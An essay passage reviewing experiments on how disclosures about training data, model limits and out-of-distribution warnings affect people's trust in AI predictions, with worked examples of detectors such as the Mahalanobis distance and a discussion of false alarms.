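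The behavioural trust measure also captured opinion rather than behaviour, because participants did not have to accept or reject any classification. The experiment included no cases designed to be out of distribution. The system was fictional, so it had no real training range for the Black faces to fall outside.

The column without examples may be the most relevant to unfamiliar cases, because people usually don't find out straight away whether a model's answer to a new case is right. They therefore can't rely on visible errors to correct their first impression. Good labels had the most influence in this column, where people had no other evidence. People who found the data highly credible trusted the system 2.25 points more than people who didn't, compared with 1.14 points in the column where the system got every face right.

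### Noticing who is missing

Accurate labels don't show how well a dataset covers different groups of people, so a developer might also show users who is in the data. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang tested this in three experiments with 769 people, again using a prototype that recognised emotions. One set of training pictures paired white faces with happiness and Black faces with sadness, so a model could learn to judge emotion by race. Another set contained only white faces. The third experiment used both sets, the reverse of each, and a set with no link between race and emotion. It had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

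Most participants did not notice that the training data was skewed. In Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*, Chen explains that participants rated a sample of happy white and unhappy Black faces as biased as a balanced one. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Black participants were more likely to see a problem, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Other participants suspected bias mainly after the system made visible mistakes about Black people.

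The all-white pictures come closest to the problem of unfamiliar cases. A Black face would be out of distribution for a model trained on them, and the gap was visible on the screen. But the outcome was again an opinion, since the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. They did not ask participants to decide whether to accept the system's answer about a particular face.

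These results look much worse for provenance disclosure than Anik and Bunt's interviews, in which 12 of 27 people said the demographics gave them a clear picture of possible biases. The format may explain some of the difference. Anik and Bunt's participants saw bar charts, on which a missing group appears as a very short bar, whereas someone looking at a page of photographs has to think of sorting the faces by race and emotion. Anik and Bunt also stated some of the problems outright, and most of their participants had a background in computing or engineering. People who say in an interview that they can spot bias may still miss it when nobody has raised the subject.

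People tend to trust a system more when its description presents racial diversity as a strength. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), Chen and Sundar showed 597 people a system with or without signs that its training data, or the people who labelled the data, were racially diverse. People who saw either sign expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. Elon University adds that they also expected it to be more accurate. Chen and Sundar attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something by how closely it resembles a familiar type. In this case, a project with diverse labellers resembles a fair one. Diverse labellers may well produce better labels, but they don't make the faces in the dataset more diverse.

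### Descriptions of data beside explanations of a model

Unlike the experiments above, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) gave some people a description of the data and others an explanation of the model. The participants were 70 health workers and trainees at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, who each used one of three dashboards for a model that predicts diabetes. The data dashboard showed how each variable was distributed, which values looked abnormal and an overall score for data quality. The model dashboard showed the main decision rules and how important each feature was. The third dashboard combined the two.

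The model dashboard explained the model as a whole rather than its output for individual patients, so it was only loosely comparable to a heat map or a patient's Shapley values.

Participants had 15 minutes to make the model more accurate by changing its training data. They could remove variables, exclude patients whose values fell outside limits they had chosen, or let the software correct common problems, and then retrain the model. The results were:

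| | Data dashboard | Model dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who improved the model | 59% | 40% | 89% |
| Manual changes that improved it | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic corrections that improved it | 43% | 34% | 59% |

People with the combined dashboard ended up with significantly more accurate models than people with the data dashboard or the model dashboard. The difference between those two groups was not significant, and it is hard to interpret because the published percentages don't fit the published group sizes. Bhattacharya and colleagues list 25 people with the data dashboard and 27 with the model dashboard, but the data dashboard's 59.25% is 16 out of 27 and the model dashboard's 40% is 10 out of 25. They may have swapped either the group sizes or the results.

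The combined dashboard may have succeeded partly because of who finished the task. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who left questions or tasks incomplete. If the three groups were about equal at the start, the combined dashboard group lost around 13 people, and the others lost about four and six. Participants found the combined version the most demanding, so those who finished it may have been more persistent or more capable than people in the other groups.

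Trust ratings and scores on a test of how well people understood the system hardly differed between the dashboards. A developer who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the choice of dashboard made no difference.

*EXMOS* mainly tested the practical skill of choosing changes that improve a model, which is different from deciding whether to follow the model. Participants saw no predictions for individual patients to accept or reject, so there were also no out-of-distribution test cases. The study gives some reason to think that data descriptions and model explanations complement each other, at least for people who have time to study both.

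### How good data can reassure too widely

A favourable description of the diabetes data can mislead someone about a patient unlike those in the data. The data came from 768 women over 21 from the Pima, a Native American people. Outliers, duplicate records, closely related variables or a shortage of patients with one of the two outcomes can lower the quality score. Software can correct several of these problems and raise the score without adding any data from men. A nurse in Maribor who saw a rating of "good" might therefore trust the prediction for a male patient more, although the rating contains no information about men.

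Cleaning the training data can increase users' trust while narrowing the range of cases the data covers. Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed 30 more health workers, one of whom said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values". Many of the odd values in this dataset were zeros that probably stood for missing measurements, so removing them was sensible. But a genuine extreme value comes from an unusual patient, and removing it means that the next similar patient will be further from anything in the training data.

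It is reasonable to trust a model somewhat more on all cases if its training data are good. A model trained on labels that were half wrong is likely to perform poorly everywhere, so accurate labels are encouraging even for a face unlike those in the training data. But trust should rise less for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. Users could easily raise it equally for both, because a description of good data gives them a single favourable impression of the system, and the screen does not show when a case falls outside what the description covers.

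In the earlier example of a hundred cases, suppose a user follows the model on 70% of the 80 familiar cases and 50% of the 20 unfamiliar ones. She gets 81.4 answers right on average. A favourable description then raises these rates to 90% and 80%, and she gets 82.6 right because the model is usually better than she is. But her correct answers on the unfamiliar cases fall from 13 to 11.8, and her detection gap halves. If the description had raised her trust only on the familiar cases, she would have got 83.8 right. In an experiment that measured only total accuracy, the description would count as a success, even if all the people it harmed belonged to one group that the training data had left out.

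None of the experiments measured this effect directly, but several results fit it. People in the Emotion Reader experiment trusted the system's competence more because of accurate labels, and people in the diversity experiment expected fairness because of who the labellers were. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether correct but unhelpful details would make a biased model seem fair and useful. As its title states, such details led to unjustified support for the model. The fullest version of the explanation included short profiles of similar candidates from the training data, but it also added charts of the candidate's scores, so the profiles may not have caused that support.

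A description of bad data can be misread in the same way. Someone who learns that a facial-expression system trained mostly on white men may stop trusting it altogether, even though it could work well for white men. Anik and Bunt found lower ratings for systems with red flags. But participants rated each system as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they would have trusted it more for some users than for others.

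Developers could reduce these misreadings by stating what the data leave out as well as their strengths, for example that a skin-cancer model was trained only on melanomas and moles. Anik and Bunt propose adding a short warning that the description can help users judge the coverage and limits of the data but can't confirm that an individual prediction is correct. A user who took this warning seriously would be less likely to treat good data as proof of a good answer, but would still have to work out which cases the data don't cover.

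## Disclosing a skin-cancer model's limits to the public

Developers can warn people about a model's limits before they start using it. Ventura and colleagues tested this approach with the melanoma network described earlier. In October 2025, 418 UK adults judged the network's outputs for 15 pictures of skin lesions. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five introductions to the system and showed everyone the same kind of output explanation. They predicted in their preregistration that people who learned about the model's limits would have the best-calibrated trust.

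### One panel and five introductions

Participants saw each picture with a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a heat map and an expert's outline of the lesion. They also saw a reliability score from 0 to 100, which measured how closely the picture matched the network's training data. A low reliability score meant people should be cautious even if the melanoma score looked decisive. The display combined an output explanation with a signal that a case might be unfamiliar to the network.

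All participants learned roughly how accurate the network was and how to spot a melanoma from features such as its border and colour. One group saw no example outputs. Three groups saw two examples: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The limits group saw one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion can change the outputs a lot. This group seems to have understood the demonstration, since it averaged 3.99 out of 5 on a short check, while the others averaged 3.40.

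For every lesion, participants used three sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed, and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a 30-question scale about their trust in the whole system.

### More trust after learning about limits

The average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Introduction | General trust scale, after the task | Trust case by case |
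|---|---|---|
| No examples | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Two confident examples | 72.1 | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident examples | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| One of each | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| One of each, plus limits | 75.2 | 73.1 |

People who learned about the model's limits trusted it more. Their case-by-case trust ratings were 6.3 points higher than those of the group without examples. The difference was statistically significant, and it was still 5.7 points after the researchers adjusted for people's general inclination to trust AI, their knowledge and the time they took. Introductions that only added examples made no reliable difference, whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

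After these adjustments, the gap between the same two groups on the general trust scale shrank from 6.8 points to 4.4 and was no longer significant. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the general scale is less sensitive to introductions. That may be right, but gaps of 4.4 and 5.7 points, each with a standard error above 2, are too similar to show that the disclosure affected only one kind of trust.

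It is also doubtful that the demonstration itself had any effect. The limits group had also seen two examples, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw one of each and no demonstration. Case by case, the limits group trusted the network only 1.9 points more than that group, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps people trust a system more when they know more about it, whatever the information is. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that telling people a model's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was 50%. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), a study of AI adoption in organisations, likewise found that understanding AI's limits builds trust.

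Another possible explanation is that participants learned that blur and bad lighting cause errors, and so had a reason to trust the model more on sharp, well-lit pictures. Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, who describe the system behind the panel in *SkinSplain*, hoped people would learn which pictures a model handles well and supply better ones. In their example, changing the brightness of a blurred picture changed how much the heat map highlighted irrelevant marks outside the lesion. If participants took picture quality into account, some of the extra trust was justified, but the average ratings can't show whether they did.

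### Calibration as a distance

To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far each participant's ratings were from the model's actual performance:

calibration distance = |average trust rating − benchmark|

They used six benchmarks, including the network's overall accuracy and, for the 15 cases the participant saw, its accuracy, precision (the share of its melanoma calls that were right) and recall (the share of melanomas it caught).

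This standard is looser than requiring trust to rise and fall from case to case. Suppose the network is right about 12 of a participant's 15 pictures, and she rates her trust at 80 every time. She counts as perfectly calibrated because her distance from the accuracy benchmark is zero, even though she trusts right and wrong outputs equally. Her detection gap would also be zero.

The limits group and the group without examples differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for case-by-case trust. On the general scale, no difference remained significant after the adjustments. Ventura and colleagues call their prediction partly confirmed, but they don't state in the main paper which group was closer to the benchmarks. The answer could vary by benchmark because the limits group gave higher ratings, which would put it closer to a benchmark above both groups' ratings but further from one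 below them.

The researchers had divided the pictures into five sets of 15, and each participant saw one set. On average, which set participants saw explained 30.6% of the variance in how well they calibrated their trust from case to case, and the introductions added only 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues infer that the cases people encounter matter more than what they are told in advance.

Much of the 30.6%, however, probably comes from how calibration is measured. If every participant rated every picture at 70, and the network was right about 11 of the 15 pictures in one set and 8 in another, the ratings would be 3 points from its accuracy in the first set and 17 points in the second. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though no participant had noticed any difference between the sets.

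The raw ratings don't have this problem, and the contrast nearly disappears in them. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variance in case-by-case trust, and the introductions added 5.4%, about half of it from differences that were consistent across sets. So people responded somewhat to the cases they saw, but they may have been responding to the scores on the screen, since they had no way to tell which outputs were right.

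### Experience without answers

Ventura and colleagues also predicted that calibration would improve over the 15 cases, but they found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or three points over the whole task. The statistical models they used to track calibration over time didn't produce reliable estimates, so calibration could still have improved slowly.

However, it would be surprising, because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. A participant who trusted a wrong output could not learn of the error and adjust.

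Feedback on a model's accuracy can have a large effect on trust. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had 1,224 people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. After 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had been right 55% or 95% of the time, depending on their group. Over the next 20, this figure influenced how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it more than the model's confidence scores did. Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too heavily on a figure from so few cases. The figure also covers all the predictions together, so people can't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

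Feedback on individual cases would seem more promising. In *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried it with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants worked through eight practice reviews. They corrected the AI's highlighting of important words, judged whether its advice was right, and then saw the answers. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to doubt the AI.

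Practice with feedback didn't improve people's decisions about when to follow the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before the practice and 30% afterwards. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. Their change from the first round to the second didn't differ significantly from that of a group that got no feedback, so tiredness could account for part of the fall.

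The choice of practice cases may have been the problem. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Participants already thought it was right about 60% of the time, when it was actually right 80% of the time, and the practice gave them no reason to raise their estimate. Showing people a model's real failures can mislead them about how often it fails.

### Why people may have ignored the reliability score

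Ventura and colleagues didn't report whether trust rose and fell with the reliability score from picture to picture, so participants may have used the score more than the averages suggest. The data are public, and comparing trust between pictures with high and low reliability scores across the five introductions would come much closer to measuring detection.

Katzke and colleagues deliberately put the score on the same scale as the trust slider, so a participant who was unsure where to set the slider could have copied the score. But there are several reasons why people might not have relied on it.

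The panel often gave conflicting signals, and the researchers made sure that each set included such cases. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the heat map overlapped with 90% of the expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11. A decisive score and a well-placed heat map can both occur with an unfamiliar picture, so they are poor grounds for dismissing a low reliability score. A participant could easily conclude, however, that two signals outweighed one.

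People also have to read the two numbers differently, because a melanoma score of 5 is a confident benign result, while a reliability score of 5 means the result deserves little confidence. Everyone was also told in the introduction that AI and people may reach conclusions by very different methods without making the predictions less valid. That is fair, but it gives people an excuse to overlook anything odd on the panel.

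The tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy across the 15 cases could earn an extra £1.50. A good guess at the average seems to have been enough to earn this bonus, so the incentives also gave participants little reason to work out which pictures were risky.

Ignoring the score may have done no harm. All the pictures came from the model's test set, and the researchers chose some because the signals disagreed, so the model might not have been much more likely to be wrong about low-scoring pictures than about the rest. Participants couldn't have discovered this without seeing the diagnoses.

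People can respond to such a score when the display is simpler. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) showed 192 members of the public imaginary results from health apps, including one for skin lesions. Some results came with a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the input resembled the training data. People trusted a result more when its score was high and less when it was low, and their willingness to act on it followed the same pattern. The display had no heat map to distract from the score, and most familiar inputs scored at least 90, so a low score stood out. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers didn't assign scores to inputs at random, so people may partly have been reacting to the inputs themselves.

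### Three ratings that barely differed

Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.87 to 0.93. Ventura and colleagues suspect that people can't reliably tell these concepts apart without guidance. Some participants may also have set the three sliders alike to save effort, since they had to do it 15 times.

When an experiment reports several ratings as separate findings, the ratings may all reflect one general impression. Anik and Bunt, for example, found that flawed training data lowered ratings of trust, fairness and comfort, which could be three effects or only one. Ratings don't always correlate closely, as Chen and Sundar's three kinds of trust showed different patterns, but researchers should check the correlations before they count the results separately.

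A general trust scale has a different weakness, which is that scores may depend far more on people's prior attitude to AI than on what they have just seen. In the skin-cancer study, the set of pictures people saw explained only 0.2% of the variance in their scores, while each extra point on a five-point measure of prior willingness to trust AI added about nine points out of 100. An experiment that used only this scale could easily miss a disclosure that helped people with particular cases.

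Ratings also differed from behaviour in the experiment by He and colleagues. People followed the AI less after the practice, but their answers to trust questionnaires hardly changed. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, higher confidence scores made people think predictions were more likely to be right, by about 7 points in one comparison, but had no clear effect on how much they said they trusted the model. Ventura and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an output, so their study can't show whether the extra trust in the limits group would have led to more overreliance.

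### Fragile outputs and familiar pictures

Because everyone had the same panel, differences between the groups came from information about the model and not from the explanation of each output. Most of the experiments on heat maps don't isolate this effect. But the limits that the researchers disclosed were about fragility, not the source of the training pictures, so this was at most distantly related to provenance disclosure.

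The pictures were also a poor test of unfamiliar cases because, though new to the network, they came from the same public collection as its training data. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), another experiment on skin-cancer decisions, also drew its 15 cases from the model's test set.

A more demanding version of the study would add pictures taken with other cameras, or of kinds of lesion missing from the training data, and tell some participants what that data covered. Even a perfect provenance disclosure could not have helped participants spot unfamiliar kinds of lesion in the original pictures, because every lesion was a melanoma or an ordinary mole, like those in the training data.

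## Warnings that a case lies outside the training range

With a case-level warning, software compares the case with the training data, so the user only has to notice the message and act on it. If the software detects every unfamiliar case and each step succeeds 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the user will complete both steps in 64% of unfamiliar cases. Using an ordinary provenance disclosure takes four steps, and the user would complete all four in 41% of them.

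The warning is still provenance information, applied to one patient. In an earlier example, two models trained on patients of different ages had the same output explanation for an 85-year-old. A program that compares her age with the ages in each model's training data would give a warning for the model trained on patients up to 60, but not for the one trained on patients up to 90.

### How software compares a case with the training data

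The simplest method is a range check. The program stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data, and gives a warning if a new case has a value outside those limits. The warning can include the reason, such as "age 85, training range 20 to 60". But one typing error in the training data, such as an age of 850, would raise the upper limit so far that no real patient could exceed it. Developers can use the 1st and 99th percentiles as limits instead, but with 30 unrelated features, 45% of ordinary cases would then have at least one value outside the limits and trigger a false alarm.

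A range check also misses odd combinations of feature values. Suppose a model prices apartments from their floor area and number of bathrooms. Both features are standardised, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the average. Bigger apartments tend to have more bathrooms, and in this example the correlation is 0.8. An apartment at (1, 2) is fairly large and has a lot of bathrooms. One at (−1, 2) has just as many bathrooms but is smaller than average. If both features range from −3 to 3 in the training data, both apartments pass the check, and a user who compared them with a published list of feature ranges would not learn that the second is unusual.

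The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the new case's values and μ is the list of averages in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives little weight to differences that are common in the training data and a lot of weight to rare ones. For two standardised features with values a and b and correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

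D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

The large apartment, at (1, 2), has a squared distance of (1 − 3.2 + 4) / 0.36 = 5.0. The small one, at (−1, 2), has a squared distance of (1 + 3.2 + 4) / 0.36 = 22.8. If the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 99% of ordinary apartments have a squared distance below 9.2. About 8% are at least as unusual as the large apartment, but fewer than one in 80,000 are as unusual as the small one. Without the correlation, both would have had a squared distance of 5.0. The small apartment has the same problem as the one with three bathrooms that misled people in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

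The Mahalanobis distance works badly when the training data form separate clusters. Suppose a model's training patients were all aged 20 to 40 or 70 to 90, with an average age of 55. A new patient aged 55 passes the range check and has a distance of zero, which marks her as the most typical patient possible, even though the model has no data on anyone between 40 and 70.

Software can detect that this patient lies outside the training range by measuring her distance from the nearest training examples. A familiar patient will usually have several training patients within about a year of her age, and this one has none. Developers typically set the distance that triggers a warning by using familiar cases that they kept out of training. The drawback is that the program has to keep the training cases, which may be confidential medical records. Developers also have to decide how to weigh the features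 against each other, such as whether a ten-year difference in age matters more than a ten-point difference in blood pressure.

Two photographs of the same mole can differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing pixels is of little use. Detectors usually compare the intermediate values that the network calculates from a picture instead.

### What detectors catch

Park and colleagues tested three detectors on networks for health apps. One used the Mahalanobis distance. Another used Gram matrices, which record how a network's internal values vary together. The third used an "energy" score calculated from the network's outputs. The researchers set each cut-off so that 95% of familiar inputs passed, which means 5% set off a false alarm. The detectors caught these percentages of the unfamiliar inputs:

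| Network | Unfamiliar input | Mahalanobis | Gram matrices | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Pictures of faces | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | Lesions from another collection | 10% | 26% | 14% |
| Lung sounds | A general collection of sounds | 98% | 97% | 8% |
| Lung sounds | Other stethoscope recordings | 46% | 42% | 7% |
| Parkinson's disease | Another Parkinson's dataset | 98% | 99% | 70% |

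The energy score might have done better if the researchers had retrained the networks for it, as its inventors recommend. The other two detectors were very good at distinguishing faces from skin lesions, but users can do that themselves. Users need more help with lesions from another collection, of which the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 10%, against a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some of the missed pictures may have been close enough to the training pictures for the network to handle them well. The Parkinson's results show that a detector can also do well on a less obvious change.

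In the earlier example of a hundred cases, a user who always follows the model gets 83 right. If she instead sets the model aside whenever she sees a warning, she gets 86.4 right with a detector as good as the Mahalanobis one was on faces. With a detector as poor as that one was on the other lesions, she gets 82.8 right, slightly fewer than with no detector.

### Helping people adjust predictions

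A detector is useful only if people act on its warnings. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, provide the most direct evidence that people do. In three experiments, they studied how people adjust an AI's predictions on cases that resemble the training data (inliers) and cases that don't (outliers). They expected people to adjust predictions too similarly for both kinds of case.

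Users who can't tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones may correct a model's predictions by the wrong amount. Suppose the predictions are 10 too high on familiar cases and 50 too high on unfamiliar ones. People who see only one kind of case can learn to subtract the right amount. Someone who sees equal numbers of both might subtract 30 every time, which is the right adjustment on average but leaves each answer off by 20.

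In the first experiment, participants did not vary their adjustments enough. Those who saw a mix of cases gave answers 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only inliers or only outliers, or about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far. The difficulty of outliers can't explain this, because people did much better when all the cases were outliers. They struggled mainly with adjusting differently for the two kinds of case.

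The second experiment added a warning when a case's feature values made it an outlier, and an "endorsement" when they made it an inlier. Warnings alone reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, endorsements alone by 28%, and both together by 49%.

People did better when the software both warned about unfamiliar cases and endorsed familiar ones than when it did only one of these. The combined benefit was close to the 53% that two independent effects would produce. In principle, either message should have been enough, because if the software endorses every familiar case, a case without an endorsement must be unfamiliar. People seem to have learned little from the absence of a message. This is a reason to label familiar cases too, although an endorsement could make people overlook the mistakes the model still makes on them.

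The messages probably didn't solve the whole problem. If unaided participants in the second experiment did about as badly as those in the first, people shown both messages would still have been 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues provide stronger evidence for warnings than the study of the red message about unusual apartments, because they measured how far people were from the best prediction on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. If a warning had made people distrust the model in general, they would have adjusted its predictions on familiar cases too much, which would have been evidence against the warning.

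The third experiment included borderline cases, which the researchers call "fringeliers", with feature values only just outside the training range. A model trained on patients up to 60 may work nearly as well at 61, but a simple warning is the same for a 61-year-old and a 90-year-old, so a user who has learned to make large corrections might make one for both. Warnings and endorsements still helped. This partly addresses the objection clinicians raised to Mingels and colleagues that age limits are crude, though a warning that stated the distance ("one year above the training range") would give users more information.

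DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues describe their messages as a simple educational intervention. In the experiment by He and colleagues, education without a signal on each case did not help, perhaps partly because users who have been taught a model's general weaknesses must still recognise which cases those weaknesses affect.

### Warnings that were never wrong

Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, studied how people use a perfect warning. They told 130 people on Mechanical Turk that a model had learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and couldn't classify other animals. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures and correct any wrong labels. The model mislabeled five pictures each time, and a yellow border marked all five as low-confidence. The mistakes were on squirrels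 and other small mammals for half of the participants, and on cats and dogs for the rest.

The researchers expected people to correct mistakes about the unfamiliar animals faster and more often than mistakes about cats and dogs. People were faster, taking 9.1 seconds on average compared with 9.6, but they corrected fewer of the five mistakes, an average of 4.25 compared with 4.57.

Harris and colleagues suggest that people who saw the unfamiliar animals became complacent because the borders were so reliable, but they note that the difference was small and may be due to chance. Complacency is an odd explanation, because a participant who trusted the borders completely and changed every yellow picture to "other" would have got all five right. The 18-second limit seems a more likely cause of missed corrections in both groups, though it doesn't explain why one group missed more.

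Participants' comments show that they used the borders in very different ways. Some looked only at the yellow pictures. Others started with those and then checked the green ones, and some ignored the colours and checked everything, which one person said "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Checking the green pictures took time and never revealed a mistake, but after only a few rounds participants couldn't be sure that later checks wouldn't find one.

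People also understood the warnings better when they could see a reason for them. Those who saw squirrels rated the clarity of the model's workings at 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for those who saw mislabelled cats and dogs and had to guess at causes such as the lighting or the breed. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how willing they were to rely on the model.

Every participant had the borders, so this experiment can't show how much they helped. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Alarcon and colleagues that compared a model whose confidence fell on difficult pictures with one that was always confident. People did better and worked faster with the first model.

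Park and colleagues found that participants were more willing to act on a health app's result when its familiarity score was high, and their study did include results without a score. Some of the inputs were graphs of a phone's movements, which most people can't judge for themselves, so a score could be the only sign that something was wrong. But a detector that misses most lesions from another collection would often give those lesions high scores, and people would trust the results more.

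### Accuracy for similar people

A warning alerts the user that something is unusual but doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested giving people a number instead. The 272 American participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as education and working hours. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

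The researchers trained a second model to predict where the AI would make mistakes. This model was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests. For each case, one set of participants saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals", meaning those in the same group, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. Everyone learned the right answer after each of ten practice cases and 40 scored ones. The average scores were:

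| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both saw a number that changed from case to case, whereas the overall accuracy was the same every time.

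The AI was wrong on eight of the scored cases. Behzad and colleagues chose them so that the case-level numbers were rightly low on half of these mistakes and misleadingly high on the other half. This let them see what happens when the signal itself is wrong. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the odds that participants followed the AI changed by these factors:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong, number low | AI wrong, number high |
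|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| The AI's confidence | 2.1 | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

The two factors for wrong predictions were not statistically significant for overall accuracy. The case-level numbers made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the number was low and more likely when it was high. Across all eight mistakes, these effects roughly cancelled out, and overreliance did not change significantly. Accuracy improved mostly because people followed the AI more often when it was right.

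Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy for similar people led to slightly better calibration than confidence did. The differences between the two groups were in that direction but were not significant. Although participants' behaviour changed, their questionnaire answers hardly differed between any of the groups, even on whether the AI "knows its own limitations".

This method doesn't detect out-of-distribution cases. A decision tree places everyone in some group, however unusual they are. Someone from another state, or from a year when wages were much higher, would get an accuracy figure calculated from Californians in 2018. A developer could avoid this by first checking whether a case is close enough to the data and, if it isn't, showing a warning instead of a number.

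The user still doesn't know how far to discount the output for an unfamiliar case. People who saw the red message about unusual apartments didn't know this either, and they corrected the model's prices too little. Giving users better guidance is hard because measuring accuracy on such cases requires similar cases with known answers, and once the developer has those, the cases are no longer so unfamiliar.

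### False alarms

Most cases in everyday use are probably familiar, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than they were in most of these experiments. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 20 of every 100 cases are unfamiliar, it gives 18 correct warnings and 4 false ones. If only 2 of every 100 are unfamiliar, it gives an average of 1.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings are false.

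A user who sees mostly false alarms may reasonably start to ignore them. With the accuracy figures from the earlier example, if two cases in a hundred are unfamiliar, rejecting the model's output at every warning gains her an average of 0.36 correct answers per hundred cases on the unfamiliar ones and loses 0.74 on the familiar ones. She would therefore do better to ignore the warnings if her only other option were to reject the output. But if she asks a colleague or orders another test, a false alarm takes some time and doesn't replace a good answer with a worse one.

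Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but the system will then miss more unfamiliar cases. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a melanoma is much worse than taking a second look at a mole, so a skin-cancer app could justify more false alarms than a program that prices apartments.

Some false alarms come from differences that have little effect on the model's output. The Mahalanobis distance increases when any feature has an unusual value, even if the model barely uses that feature. The detector that Mougan and colleagues built from explanations avoided such a false alarm, but it worked on batches of cases, whereas a doctor needs a warning about one patient.

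### Changes that a detector misses

A change too small to see in one case can be obvious in a batch. Suppose a new scanner makes every image brighter by half a standard deviation. A single image would look ordinary, but the average of 250 images would be about eight standard errors from the old average, which is almost impossible by chance. Hospitals could therefore combine warnings on individual cases with batch checks like those Roschewitz and colleagues tested. The batch check would show the hospital that its images had changed, but it would not show the doctor which outputs were wrong.

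Other problems don't show up in the input, so a detector that compares only inputs can't detect them. For example, vaccination has made COVID-19 less deadly, a disease may have become rarer, or the diagnoses in the training records may have been biased. For these problems, users need the dates of the training data, the disease rates and the way doctors made the diagnoses.

### Trusting the detector instead of the model

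People may also rely on the detector instead of their own judgement. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, participants followed wrong predictions more when the number beside them was misleadingly high. A missing warning could have a similar effect if users come to treat it as approval. The results from DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that people don't infer much from a missing warning at first, but that could change after months of using a detector that is usually right.

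Suppose the user in the hundred-case example can sometimes spot unfamiliar cases herself. Without a detector, she follows the model on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and gets 83.4 cases right. If she instead relies only on a detector that performs as poorly as the Mahalanobis detector did on lesions from another collection, she gets 82.8 right. She would do better to keep checking for unfamiliar cases herself and treat each warning as an extra reason for doubt.

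A detector should also come with a provenance disclosure, because whether it deserves trust depends on the kinds of unfamiliar cases its developers tested it on. A developer who had tested the Mahalanobis detector only on faces could truthfully advertise that it caught all of them.

Users can more easily judge how seriously to take a warning when it includes the reason. A user who reads "age 85, training range 20 to 60" can check that the patient's age was entered correctly and consider whether age matters for this decision, neither of which she could do from a reliability score of 11 out of 100 alone.
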